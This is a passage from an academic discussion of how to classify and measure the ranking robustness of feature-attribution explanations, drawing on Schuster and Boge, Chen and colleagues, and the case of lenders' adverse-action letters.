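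The second condition also covers attacks that change the prediction but keep the explanation, because each case includes the model's output. A method that met only the first condition could hide such an attack, since it might give the same explanation to two similar images that the model classifies differently. Chen and colleagues' test of ranking robustness does not cover these attacks, because their adversary always keeps the predicted class.

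The two conditions can contradict each other when applied to rankings. Suppose d is 1 − P@k and the tolerance δ is below 1/k, so that similar cases must have the same top-k set. If the output changes gradually with the input, all cases connected by a chain of small steps must then have the same set, as with the rectangles. But if two of those cases are more than ε′ apart, the second condition requires their explanations to differ. Setting δ slightly above 1/k removes the contradiction for a list of three, since the list can then change by one feature at each step. There is no such compromise for k = 1, because replacing the only feature changes the whole list.

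The choice of d also decides whether a correct explanation passes. The gradients of the two rectangles are 0.141 apart in l2 distance, so they meet the first condition if d is that distance and δ is 0.2. If d is 1 − P@1, their distance is 1, the maximum, and they fail. Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary for trust, though not as proof that an explanation is correct. With a rank-based distance, the criteria are not strictly necessary, because these gradients fail the first condition even though both are correct.

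Ranking is also useful for applying the criterion for several methods, which involves neither readers nor attackers. Schuster and Boge convert one method's output into the form of the other's before comparing them, for example by turning Shapley values into a heat map. When two methods' scores are in different units, converting both to ranks is often the simplest way to compare them.

Agreement in rank is desirable only if the methods measure the same thing. Schuster and Boge say that the methods must share a goal, which rules out comparing a SHAP explanation of a whole model with a LIME explanation of one prediction. The requirement should also rule out some comparisons between explanations of the same prediction. For the applicant with all three warning signs, the gradient ranks the short employment record first and the Shapley values rank it last. Both rankings are correct, but they measure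 different things about the prediction.

The account is conceptual and includes no new experiments. Schuster and Boge note that the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria damages trust. Benchmarks in which the correct explanation is known could test whether explanations that pass are more often correct.

### Four choices behind a claim of robustness

Much of the disagreement comes from claims that leave out part of what they assert. A claim that an explanation is robust has to specify which inputs count as similar, what has to stay fixed between them, how to compare the two explanations, and whether the result is an average or a worst case. The tests in this table all go by the name of robustness or stability:

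| Test | Similar inputs | What stays fixed | Comparison | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | A small neighbourhood | Nothing further | Distance between scores, divided by distance between inputs | Worst |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Images that look the same | All class outputs, nearly | Distance from a target map | Worst |
| Chen and colleagues, P@k under attack | A limited l2 distance | Predicted class | Membership of the top k | Worst |
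| Chen and colleagues, thickness with noise | Random nearby inputs | Nothing further | Gaps between scores | Average |
| Huang and colleagues, probability of failure | Random changes within a budget | Predicted class | Correlation below 0.4 | Average |
| Kiourti and colleagues | A limited distance | Logit, within a tolerance | Distance between scores | Average |

The word "ranking" describes only the comparison, and only partly. The researcher still has to choose k, decide whether order within the top k counts, and decide how to treat near ties and neighbouring pixels. The sign of the scores matters too. Chen and colleagues describe gradient explanations as selecting the features with the largest magnitudes, but they define the gap as the difference between signed scores. With scores of −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the first feature ranks highest by magnitude but lowest by signed score.

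Whether ranking robustness is classified under interpretability or adversarial resistance mostly reflects which inputs are counted as similar and whether robustness is averaged over them or measured in the worst case. Someone concerned with readers would count inputs as similar if readers treat them alike, and would average over the cases readers encounter. Someone concerned with attackers would include every input an attacker can reach, and would measure the worst case. But purpose and method don't always match in this way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue from interpretability but measure a worst case, while Chen and colleagues argue for protection against attacks but include an average over random noise.

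Stating the four choices therefore settles what a given test measures, so readers can interpret its result without classifying the test. The remaining dispute is about what has to stay fixed. Ideally this would be the model's reasons for the prediction, since an explanation should change when they do. But checking that the reasons stayed fixed would require a faithful explanation of both inputs, which is what the researcher was hoping to find. The predicted class, the logit and the list of class outputs are all substitutes for those reasons, and they can match while the gradients differ, as with the rectangles.

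Ranking robustness is therefore best classified as a kind of robustness, not as part of interpretability or adversarial resistance. It compares order instead of distance because order suits readers' needs. Keeping the ranking stable when the input changes counts as adversarial resistance only if the changes come from someone who wants to distort the list, rather than from a scanner or a typing error. In both cases, a stable ranking can support interpretability in the wide sense, provided that the list was faithful to begin with.

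A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, suggests a similar division. Its entry on adversarial attacks separates those that change the explanation while the prediction stays fixed from those that change the prediction while the explanation stays fixed. Evaluators measure the distance between the attacked output and either the original or the attacker's target, then report an overall distance or the share of attacks that pass a threshold. According to the entry, they can adapt the approach to other types of explanation by choosing a suitable similarity measure. A ranking attack fits this description as an adversarial attack with a rank-based measure, so it does not need its own category.

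Other surveys have no obvious place for ranking robustness. Subhash and colleagues observe that Arya and colleagues' 2019 taxonomy considers only faithfulness and monotonicity for evaluation, and that the reviews by Carvalho and colleagues (2019) and Zhou and colleagues (2021) list various properties in words without examining the mathematics. A verbal list can easily put one property under two headings, or two properties under one, because only the formulas show what distinguishes them.

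### What the classification changes in practice

The claim that stable rankings help readers needs to be tested with readers. Researchers could show participants pairs of cases that the participants judge equivalent, keep the length and layout of the explanations the same, and vary only whether the feature order changes between the two cases. If stable rankings help, participants who see them should be better at predicting the model's answer to a third case. The explanations would have to be equally faithful in both groups, since a difference in faithfulness could otherwise account for the result. A high P@k under attack cannot replace such a study because it does not measure what readers learned.

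To support a claim about attackers, an evaluator needs to use the strongest attack they can find and state what the attacker wants. Average overlap can hide a serious failure. Suppose a lender's letters each give four reasons and P@4 under attack averages 95 per cent. If no letter loses more than one reason, one letter in five has had a reason replaced. An adversary who wants to keep age out of a letter needs to change only one reason, and P@4 for that letter would still be 75 per cent. Counting how often the attack removes a particular feature would be a better measure.

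For readers, k should be the number of features they see and use, which is at most four in a letter that follows the American guidance. Chen and colleagues use k = 8 for tabular data. If the first four of those eight features swapped places with the last four, P@8 would stay at 100 per cent even though every reason in the letter had changed. If the last four dropped out of the top eight, P@8 would fall to 50 per cent, but the letter would be the same. The right k also depends on the reader's task. Schuster and Boge suggest that a researcher debugging a model needs more faithful detail, while a user deciding whether to trust one prediction usually needs something simpler. For example, the researcher might need k = 50 and the user k = 3.

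The repairs differ too. If two features are nearly tied and their order confuses readers, the designer can list them as equally important. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and an attacker gains nothing by swapping the two. R2ET handles the same tie by training the network to respond more strongly to one feature than to the other. That may be a reasonable precaution against an attacker, but it makes the bank's letters more consistent by changing how the bank makes its decisions.

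The classification also affects who is responsible for a failure. If noise reorders the list, the fault lies with whoever chose the explanation method and its layout, or with the developer of a model that changes too abruptly to explain. If an outsider tampered with the input, the outsider is to blame, though the operator may have neglected to protect the system. An applicant who receives the wrong reasons cannot tell these cases apart, but in all of them Regulation B requires the lender to give her the principal reasons for the refusal.

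All of this assumes that the provider of the explanation wants it to be accurate. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where the provider and the user both want the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. In an adversarial setting, the provider can be the adversary and doesn't need to perturb any input. A lender that doesn't want to mention age can choose a baseline that moves age from fourth place to fifth, or explain its decisions with a different model. The resulting list could pass every test of ranking robustness that perturbs the input, because those tests don't vary the model or the explanation method.
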